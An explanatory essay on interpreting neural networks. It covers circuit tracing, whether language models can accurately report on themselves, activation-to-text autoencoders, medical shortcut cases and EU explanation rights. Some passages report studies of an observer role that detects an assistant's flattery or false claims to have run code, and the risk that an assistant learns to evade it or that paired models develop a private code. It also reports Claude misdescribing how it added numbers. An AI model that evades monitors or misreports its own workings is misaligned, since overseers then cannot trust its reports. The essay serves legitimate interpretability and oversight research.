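Inside a language model, attention steps alternate with blocks of ordinary units, most of which respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic replaced the blocks of an 18-layer language model with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which they trained to imitate the blocks in a form that is easier to read. The transcoder describes the blocks' activity in terms of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often say what a feature responds to, such as plural nouns. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the transcoder reads the input to the block at each layer and predicts the outputs of that block and all later ones.

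Researchers can test the imitation by replacing all the blocks and running the resulting *replacement model*. With the largest transcoder, it chooses the same most likely next word (or piece of a word) as the original on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the work. This is impressive, since a language model has many thousands of options at each step. But on the other half, the replacement model gives a different answer, so it can't explain why the original gave its answer.

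Researchers therefore correct the replacement model for the prompt they are studying. Suppose a block outputs 10 and the features account for only 8. The researchers add the missing 2 as an *error term*, which makes the replacement model agree with the original exactly. This agreement is not evidence that the features are right, because the error term guarantees it. The correction applies only to that prompt. If the block outputs 5 for another prompt and the features give 6, adding the old correction would give 8 instead of 5.

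The researchers then draw a graph of how the features influence each other and the answer. Graphs made with *circuit-tracer*, a free software package on PyPI, show error terms as separate nodes. An arrow from an error term means that something in the original model affected the answer, but the features don't show what. If most of the influence on an answer comes from error terms, the graph explains little, even if its labels look sensible.

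A graph can also be misleading when the errors are tiny. Suppose the original model goes from the word "Dallas" to Texas, and from Texas to the answer "Austin". Because features in an early layer can contribute directly to every later layer, the transcoder could go directly from Dallas to Austin. It might still reproduce the activity that stands for Texas, and so match every layer, even though this activity had no influence on its answer. Matching the activity in each layer is therefore not enough to make an explanation faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that an explanation should have the same causal structure as the network, and this stricter requirement is the one to use. Researchers can test it by suppressing the activity for Texas in the original model and checking whether the answer changes.

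### Is a circuit part of the network or a model of it?

The word "circuit" can refer to either a part of a network or a description of it. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are part of the network, because they consist of about 50,000 weights that an engineer could point to in the file. The graph of a language model's features is a description, like an anatomical drawing. Its nodes belong to a transcoder that Anthropic trained separately, and the original model would be the same without it. Rabiza describes a similar step in the study of mechanisms generally, where scientists first identify the working parts and may then combine what they have learned into an explanatory model.

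The adding network shows how easy it is to confuse the two meanings. Its activity carries five frequencies, and removing any of them substantially harms its performance. But its waves are slightly irregular, unlike the perfect waves in the formula. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the middle layer's activity that fit the formula for the sum, the network's error fell by 77%. The formula therefore describes a slightly better adding machine than the one they trained, which makes it an idealised, though very accurate, model of the network. Even here, researchers made g and had to check it against h.

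### What a joint explanation has to establish

Suppose that the bank's engineers open their network and find a quantity s that they believe represents insecure work. To explain both the network's refusals and people's defaults with it, they need evidence for three claims:

1. *What the network computes.* It calculates s from changes of address, short contracts and gaps between jobs, and a higher s leads to a higher score.
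2. *What this stands for.* The quantity s represents insecure work.
3. *Whether the world is so.* Insecure work makes people default.

The engineers can test what the network computes by varying the inputs to see how s changes, then overwriting s to see how the score changes. They need only the network to do this.

Establishing what s stands for is harder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activity must carry information about insecure work, the network must use that information, and the activity must be able to misrepresent someone's work. For example, if the engineers copy s from an applicant with an insecure job into a run for an applicant with a secure one, the network should treat the second applicant's job as insecure.

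However, s might also meet all these conditions for youth, since young people tend to move more often and have shorter contracts. To tell the two apart, the engineers could compare 55-year-olds on short contracts with 25-year-olds in permanent jobs. If s is high for the older group and low for the younger one, insecure work is the better interpretation. If the application form doesn't ask for age, the engineers will have to get it from somewhere else.

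The claim that insecure work causes defaults needs evidence about borrowers. Suppose a region requires employers to make temporary contracts permanent. If the default rate then falls from 8% to 5% among the affected workers but stays at 8% among similar workers in a neighbouring region, that would be good evidence for the claim, whatever s turns out to represent.

If all three claims hold, the bank can tell the refused applicant that the network inferred from her three moves that her work was insecure, and that insecure work does put her at risk of default.

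## Models that report on themselves

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, it replies in words. In the notation f ← h ← g, the network h then produces its own explanation g, so the question of whether a model can explain itself can be taken literally.

Suppose the bank has a language model read each application and recommend a decision. The model recommends refusing an applicant, and when a loan officer asks why, it replies that her job looks insecure. A language model produces text one word at a time, and the network runs again for each word. The runs that produced the refusal are over by the time the officer asks, so the reply comes from new runs, whose input includes the application, the refusal and the question. The reply is another output of the network, and it can be wrong just as the refusal can. To check it, the bank could edit the application so that her job looks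 secure and see whether the recommendation changes.

In a transformer, attention steps in the new runs read the activity that the network computed for earlier words, so some information about how it reached the refusal is still available. The output of the last layer is not available, because no later attention step reads it. Only experiments can show whether a reply uses any of this information.

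### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with how it says it does. They traced the computation using a graph of features from a replacement model, and found two paths running at once. One estimated the rough size of the answer, at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so Claude answered 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got there, Claude described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

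These are different algorithms, even though they give the same answer. Suppose an engineer could change the total of the last digits from 15 to 5 during the calculation. With the school method, there would be nothing to carry, and the answer would drop to 85. With the traced method, the last digit would still be 5 and the rough size would still be 92, so the answer would stay at 95.

The graph is only a model of Claude, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the reply was wrong. But the researchers derived the graph from Claude's activity during the sum, while Claude probably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations. It had to learn without that guidance how to do sums in a single run. The school method in the reply still explains well why 95 is correct, which is a different question from how Claude reached it. In the same way, the bank's language model's reply about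 insecure work might be a good account of why people default, even if the refusal depended on something else in the application.

### Sarkar's argument

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), Advait Sarkar argues that a language model's account of its own output is never an explanation. An explanation has to reflect the mechanical process that produced the output, but the model's account is only more predicted text and does not accurately reflect that process. Sarkar proposes calling these accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they supposedly describe. He thinks they can help people think critically about an output, but do harm when people mistake them for the model's reasoning.

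The argument gives a good reason to check a self-report before trusting it, but "cannot" is too strong. Where a description comes from doesn't determine whether it is accurate. A surgeon who has learned anatomy only from books can describe her own liver correctly. A report can also be right about a network without describing its mechanism. For example, "I would have accepted her if she had not moved three times" is a claim about h that the bank can test.

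For models without special training, the evidence supports Sarkar. Two teams gave the language model Qwen3-8B questions with a hint about the answer, let it respond, and then asked whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The model said yes in only 0.4% of cases in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), but in at least 99% of cases in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). Both teams had included about as many cases where the hint mattered as cases where it didn't, so the model's answers contained almost no information about itself. The answers probably depended on how each team phrased the question.

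*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) suggests that such failures occur because developers normally reward language models for accurate statements about the outside world but not about themselves.

Models can get better at reporting on themselves if developers reward them for it. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change its responses, then tested it on a kind of hint that was not in the training data. In these prompts, a user described a quarrel, said who they thought was to blame, and asked for the model's view. After training, the model said that its view depended on the user's opinion in 82% of the cases where it did and in 9% of the cases where it didn't. It did much worse with hints in multiple-choice questions, where it reported an influence in 83% of the cases where there was one and in 53% of the cases where there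 wasn't.

Some self-reports may be accurate even without such training. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, Anthropic found a small set of activity patterns in Claude that correspond to words, and Claude can report which of them are active. The patterns also influence its answers. When researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. But when they suppressed the whole set, Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions. Much of its processing therefore happens outside these patterns, and Claude may be unable to report on it. The two paths for adding 36 and 59 could be an example.

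### Testing for privileged access

An accurate self-report doesn't show that a model has looked inside itself, because an outsider can do fairly well just by reading carefully. In the test with quarrels, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the conversations and identified 67% of the cases where the user's opinion mattered, with 12% false alarms.

A model has *privileged access* if it can describe itself better than another model can describe it, given the same training and information. To test for this, researchers collect facts about a target model, such as how its answers change when they edit its prompts. They train one copy of the target to predict these facts and train a different model on the same examples. If the copy does better on new cases, it may be using something that the examples don't contain. But the copy might also just be better at the task, so researchers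 usually repeat the test with the two models' roles swapped.

The test is awkward because training changes the copy but not the target, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Strictly speaking, the trained copy therefore explains an earlier version of itself.

### Li and colleagues' three tasks

Li and colleagues first trained the explainer to describe what features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, such as city names. They inserted each feature into the explainer's input where a word would normally go. To score a description, they had another language model use it to predict how active the feature would be on each word of some sample texts, then measured the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

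The explainers were also tested on Llama's entire activity at one point in a text, a kind of input that had not been part of their training. Llama scored 49.7 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. Llama also learned faster. In the feature task, after training on 0.8% of the data, Llama reached 71% of its final score and Qwen reached 35% of its own.

But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 49.3, not significantly different from Llama-3.1-8B's score for explaining itself. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 12.6, but this rose to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a converter to match its activity to that of the smaller model. So the scores depended on whether the explainer could read activity in Llama-3.1-8B's format, and part of Qwen's disadvantage may have come from a poor converter.

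For the next task, they took sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of the activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the target's next word would change, and what it would be. In the last task, it had to predict whether removing a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question would change the target's answer, and to what. These are the percentages of cases in which each explainer got both parts right:

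| Task | Model explained | Qwen explains | Llama explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activity | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Replaced activity | Llama | 41.7 | 48.6 |
| Removed hint | Qwen | 62.7 | 14.6 |
| Removed hint | Llama | 33.1 | 18.2 |

With replaced activity, each model explained itself better than the other model did. But part of this advantage doesn't depend on reading activity. Without the replacement activity, Qwen still got 59.9% right about itself, more than Llama did with it. Qwen may have predicted what a model with its own knowledge and habits would write next. Similarly, someone who always confuses Austria with Australia can predict their own mistakes on a geography test by taking the test.

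With hints, Qwen explained both models better than Llama did, so Llama had no advantage in explaining itself. Li and colleagues instead compare each explainer's scores on the two models, and point out that each explained itself better than it explained the other. This is some evidence that being the same model helps, because if one model were easier to explain, both explainers should have done better on that one. But Llama barely learned the task. Its score of 18.2 for explaining itself was below the 21.0 it got before training, and it named the new answer correctly only about as often as chance.

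### The Qwen and Llama study of 2026

Karvonen and colleagues asked about much more varied behaviour. They used an automated system to search a model's responses to real users' messages for anything surprising, then edit the messages to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code defined a function with two inputs called "max" and "min", and Gemma wrongly took these to be the limits of the function's output. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

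Each such experiment provides a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less.

One experiment tested for privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen, then asking both about 1,497 new cases. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. In a second experiment with Llama as the target and 1,392 new cases, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversations, so everything they learned may have been available to a good reader of those conversations.

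### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from the one Li and colleagues got with hints, since both teams used the same two models. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile. An earlier study by Binder and colleagues (2024), using GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, found no privileged access in a task with hints. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that with such varied questions, a model has to learn how the target generally behaves before it can learn to use inside information. If so, more training data might reveal an advantage. In the feature task, however, Llama already had a large lead over Qwen with very little data. That was a different task, but its result doesn't support the idea that the advantage appears late.

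The two studies conflict less if we compare how well Llama and Qwen explain the same model. Neither study then shows that Llama explains itself better than Qwen explains Llama in a task about edited prompts. The remaining conflict is over the hint task, where Qwen had a large lead in explaining itself in the earlier study. Llama's failure to learn that task could account for much of the lead, because it was gone in the later study, where Llama did learn the task.

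The tasks also differ in what a model can work out in a single run. To predict which option it would choose without a hint, Qwen could simply answer the question, and its answer would be a good prediction of Qwen's choice but not of Llama's. In the later study, the model had to give a single yes or no about how often a whole response would contain some behaviour, so it could not write the response first and check. If this is the right explanation, being the same system helps mainly when a model can repeat the relevant step or when researchers give it activity in its own format, and people usually have neither case in mind when they ask a model why it did something.

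### Turning activity into text

Instead of asking a model about itself, researchers can train a second model to translate its activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the target. One copy receives the activity a from a single point in a text and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity. The better the reconstruction â, the greater the reward for the description. The measure of success is

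1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − ā‖²

where E is an average over many texts and ā is the average activity. A reconstruction that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This method trains a translator without knowing the right translations, but it rewards descriptions for being useful to the other copy, whether or not they are true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalise text that drifts too far from normal language. The descriptions are readable, but they include invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

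The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify something that influences the target. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had it write the second. The description of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with the related words, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and added the difference between the two to Claude's own activity. When the added difference was strong enough, the couplet's ending changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

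In another case, an early version of the same model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. Karvonen and colleagues are less impressed by such successes, because they found that Claude Opus could guess the causes in the published examples from a description of the behaviour alone.

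They also tested whether this tool and two others that read activity would help an AI agent predict the effects of edits. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, the agent scored 0.814 when it read only the conversation, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. (The score is the chance that the agent rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.) Their analysis of the descriptions suggests why the tools didn't help. When an edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two in only 3 of 479 cases.

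For example, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named one. It chose "xqc", which it copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked him because he was famous. The descriptions may have been accurate about what was active in the network, but that activity did not cause the choice.

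The tools do help in tests where developers have trained a model to misbehave. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the planted behaviour leaves traces that stand out as unrelated to the conversation. Ordinary behaviour depends on something already in the conversation.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks completely. In December 2026, it announced that it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason for the change is that people may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods that inspect a model's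 activity directly. The team also investigates misbehaviour, for which it often needs to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision. Descriptions of activity may well show what a model was thinking about, but the tests on Gemma suggest that they are a poor guide to what led to a decision.

### One network in two roles

The closest thing so far to a network that explains itself is a November 2026 system described in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*. Researchers gave the model Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the *observer*, which answers questions about the ordinary assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can read the activity behind the assistant's responses. Its training included predicting how the assistant would begin a reply and judging replies the assistant had written under a hidden instruction,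 such as to talk like a pirate.

The researchers then tested whether the observer could recognise kinds of misconduct it had not been trained on, such as flattering the user or falsely claiming to have run code. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.907 on average. The assistant, asked directly and without special training, scored 0.776. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same examples as the observer, scored 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take the observer's advantage over these larger models as evidence of privileged access.

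The comparison probably exaggerates the observer's advantage. Another outside model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.828 from the conversations alone, with no training for the task. It scored 0.995 in the tests about invented code and pretending to be human, so the misconduct was plain from the text. The two trained outsiders scored only about 0.6 on those tests. They must have failed for some reason other than a lack of inside information, perhaps because the training didn't suit them. The observer's lead over GLM-5.3, about 0.08, is a fairer estimate of its advantage. That lead disappeared when both models reasoned before answering (0.823 and 0.822). The researchers leave open whether the observer reads the assistant's internal states or has only learned to predict its behaviour.

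The researchers also trained the assistant to report on itself in the first person, using much the same examples. The assistant scored 0.877, and the separate observer scored 0.907. The two training procedures differed in a few details, but the result suggests that a network describes itself at least as well when describing is a separate job. Developers train the assistant to be helpful and the observer only to be accurate, and they hide the observer's answers from the assistant.

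Sharing weights makes this separation hard to maintain. Training the observer also changed the assistant, although the researchers tried to prevent this. The new assistant's answers to direct questions about its conduct scored 0.892, up from 0.776. This side effect is welcome, but an assistant that behaves badly could also make its observer worse. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade them.

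So one network can both produce a report and be its subject, but the two roles remain distinct because the report can conflict with the network's behaviour. Suppose the bank's language model reports that it ignores changes of address, and tests show that it doesn't. If the report is meant as an explanation, it is wrong and the bank should correct it. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could instead train a model to behave as its explanations describe. The bank would then keep the report and change the network until it ignored changes of address. The report would become true, but it would have served as an instruction to the network, and it would give the refused applicant a false account of why the old version turned her down.

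## Explanations of systems that decide about people

Mistaking an explanation of a network for an explanation of the world can harm people when a hospital or bank acts on the network's output. In the 1990s, a research project to identify which pneumonia patients needed to be hospitalized came close to causing this kind of harm.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict a patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77. The team still decided not to try the networks on patients.

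The warning came from a less accurate model made of readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The team asked the doctors about it, as one member recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for anyone with pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

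The team found the asthma rule in the rule-based model, although people sometimes retell this as a discovery about the inside of a neural network. The team inferred that the networks must have learned the same pattern from the same patients. The rule-based model was not a surrogate for the networks, because the researchers had trained it on patients' outcomes, not the networks' outputs. The inference was still reasonable, and an engineer could test it by running a network on the same patient with and without the entry for asthma.

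A example with made-up numbers shows why the pattern was dangerous. Suppose that 20% of patients with asthma and pneumonia would die at home, but only 5% die in intensive care, and that 11% of all patients die. A network trained on hospital records will predict 5% for the patients with asthma, which is correct as long as hospitals keep treating them as before. If a hospital trusts the prediction and sends them home, 20% will die. Asthma did lower the risk the model predicted, and patients with asthma in the records did die less often, but this was because of their treatment and not because asthma protected them.

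In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls such a model correct for a health insurer but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die with the usual care, whereas a doctor wants to know what would happen to a patient without it. The doctors could distinguish these questions because they knew how hospitals treat asthma, which the patient data did not include. Oh and Jin argue that such a premise must always come from outside the model.

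Caruana and colleagues later went back to the records of 14,199 of the patients with a model designed to be both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a patient:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The model also has a few terms for pairs of facts. Each f is a graph that a doctor can look at, and the total is the logarithm of the odds of dying. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to 14% if the patient is otherwise average. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least another 1, which raises it to at least 30%. The model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model was roughly as good as the networks.

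The model had also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, but this time the pattern was visible in a graph. Two other graphs, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, showed similar patterns that the earlier project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

A doctor can edit the asthma graph by setting it to zero or redrawing it. Setting it to zero is still wrong, because the model would then predict as if asthma added no risk. The doctor can't get the right value from the records, because hospitals had usually given these patients intensive care, and has to estimate it from medical knowledge.

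### Letters on an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any visible difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis. Janizek explained to the Allen School (2021) that a system trained on such data can simply learn to recognise the dataset.

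The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a hospital system in Valencia. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection. DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop, but it also occurred in simpler models and remained when they counted a Spanish patient as infected only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in the image.

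They then used heat maps to see which parts of an image mattered. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that radiographers add to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the sources. To check that the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the healthy image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the other. They also tried 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Only four of these had a larger effect on the healthy image, and none did on the other. The test used a single pair of images, so it doesn't show how often the letters decided a diagnosis, but it leaves little doubt that the network responded to them. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the odds about 700-fold.

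An explanation that mentions the letters is therefore true of the network. But letters on an X-ray don't cause COVID-19, and at another hospital the same style of lettering is unrelated to who is infected. The asthma pattern held among real patients while their care stayed the same, whereas this one existed only because of how researchers had assembled their data. People could recognise the problem only if they knew what the letters are for and where the images came from.

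Testing at another hospital does not catch every such problem. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals too. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network can use sex as a clue and look reliable at both. In the extreme case that Oh and Jin describe, no test on real patients would reveal the false clue. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. That follows if half of the performance came from clues that fail elsewhere and some of the rest came from clues like sex, but they could not say how small the minority was.

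These networks probably affected few patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News, in *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts*, that they were rarely or never used clinically. Several hospitals had installed at least one of them, possibly only for research.

### Models that people can read

If a hospital follows Rudin's advice and uses readable models for high-stakes decisions, a doctor can read h itself instead of a separate g, so no information can be lost in going from h to g. Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age and blood pressure. The pneumonia model is good evidence for this.

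A readable model can still be wrong about the world. The asthma graph described the model perfectly and was still dangerous as a guide to sending patients home. Caruana and colleagues warn that readable models tempt people to interpret them causally. If one fact were removed and the model retrained, the graphs for other facts would change, because the facts are correlated. A graph therefore can't directly measure what a fact does to patients.

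Models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. This model had 4,456 terms, too many for a doctor to read. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, they show the six largest terms. Four of these count earlier hospital stays; the patient had had 40, including 19 in the past year. Together the six terms add 1.5 points to the patient's score, which is about 5 points above average, so most of the difference comes from terms the doctor doesn't see. Selecting six terms from thousands again creates a g separate from the model.

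The six terms also explain the model's prediction better than they explain the patient's illness. Past hospital stays predict another stay well, but they don't explain why this patient keeps falling ill. Caruana and colleagues had to infer the cause from two of the patient's medicines, which suggested a stubborn infection and heart disease.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that readability is the right goal. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as safety or freedom from discrimination. If there are other ways to achieve these ends, treating opacity as the problem rules out good solutions. For example, a bank can check whether its network makes more mistakes about women than about men without understanding the network's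 weights. Medicine offers some support for this view, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

Krishnan is right that interpretability is a means, but how well the alternatives work depends on whether people know what to look for. A test at another hospital revealed that something was wrong with the X-ray networks before anybody had explained them. A similar test would probably have missed the pneumonia network's mistake, because doctors at the other hospital would also have sent patients with asthma to intensive care. A trial that followed the network's advice might have exposed the mistake, but patients would have died. The team could have asked the doctors in advance which patients received special treatment, but the readable rule prompted that question.

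Caruana and colleagues write that the team could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, but rejected them because it couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. Readable models are most valuable for finding mistakes that nobody has thought to test for. Rudin's advice is hard to fault where these models are as accurate as a network, but it is harder to follow with X-rays, because individual pixels have no medical meaning. Hospitals using X-rays have to rely more on the other means Krishnan has in mind, such as collecting images of sick and healthy patients in the same way.

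### What European law requires

People rarely get to choose which kind of model an institution uses to assess them, but European law gives them some right to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency later told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good. It claimed that trade secrets entitled it to withhold anything more.

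An Austrian court asked an expert what the agency should disclose to the woman it had scored. The expert's list included the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the result. The court then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that, under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person seriously affected by a fully automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Providing a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

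A bank therefore doesn't meet its legal duty by handing over its weight file. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the applicant has received an explanation she doesn't understand. The Court requires one she can understand, because its purpose is to let her contest the decision. The words "actually applied" also rule out a simple account that doesn't match the system, so faithfulness matters in law as well as in philosophy. If the Austrian court confirms that the agency's real assessment differed from the score it sent, the agency has to explain how it reached the real one.

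The right covers h but not f. The agency has to explain how it used the woman's data, but not why people like her would fail to pay a phone bill. An accurate answer about how different data would have changed the result can even mislead someone about f, for example if the refused loan applicant takes it as a reason to stop moving house.

Still, an explanation of h can help people argue about f. A loan applicant who learns that his moves counted against him can reply that he moved to look after a sick parent and has had the same job for ten years. The network lacked these facts, and a loan officer can reconsider the decision with them in mind.

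The person cannot easily check whether the bank's explanation is true. The Court partly addresses this by ruling that a company can't simply refuse to answer because of trade secrets. The company has to show the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to ask an organisation to explain what role an AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even when an employee makes the final decision using the system's output. The system must be intended for a use on the Act's high-risk list, other than critical infrastructure. According to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), high-risk uses include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications. The decision must also have legal or similarly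 significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

In these systems, the thing to be explained is a decision that people and a network made together. If the network recommended approving a loan and the loan officer refused it, even a perfect explanation of the network would not explain the refusal.

It is less clear when people can start to use this right. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date of the Act. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Article 86 is not among the postponed rules, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date has not changed. But the amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, also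 postpones the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. A bank might therefore argue that its system does not legally count as high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86 before then.

The same postponement delays a duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* describes this duty as a right of the people concerned. Until the duty applies, someone might have a right under the Act to ask about a system without having been told that it exists. The GDPR has similar duties, but only for fully automated decisions.

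### What an applicant, a doctor and an auditor need

The refused applicant needs to know which of her details counted against her, whether they were correct, and what would have changed the decision. The bank can learn all of this by checking its records and running the network on altered applications. If she plans to change something, she also needs to know whether the change would make her better able to repay, and the bank needs evidence about borrowers to tell her that. A bank without such evidence should say so, because she may otherwise mistake an explanation of its network for financial advice.

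A doctor choosing between treatments needs to know what would happen to this patient under each of them. She can't learn this from a model that predicts how patients fare with the usual care, even if she understands how the model works. Explanations of the model help her mainly by showing when to ignore it. She should disregard a prediction if asthma has lowered the patient's predicted risk, or if a diagnosis depends on the letters on an X-ray. A heat map that highlights the lungs is less informative, because the COVID-19 networks sometimes produced such maps while still relying on the letters.

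An auditor examines thousands of decisions and can handle more detail. To test whether a network uses a person's sex or makes more mistakes about one group than another, an auditor needs the formula and lists of scores that would have told the Austrian customer too little, or too much at once. An auditor with access to the weights can also check that the explanations given to applicants are faithful, which applicants cannot do themselves.

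An auditor with full access to the network cannot tell from that alone whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. The bank could find out roughly how many would have by lending to a random sample of applicants the network would refuse. If 170 out of 200 repaid, the auditor could estimate that about 85% of the people the network refused would have repaid.
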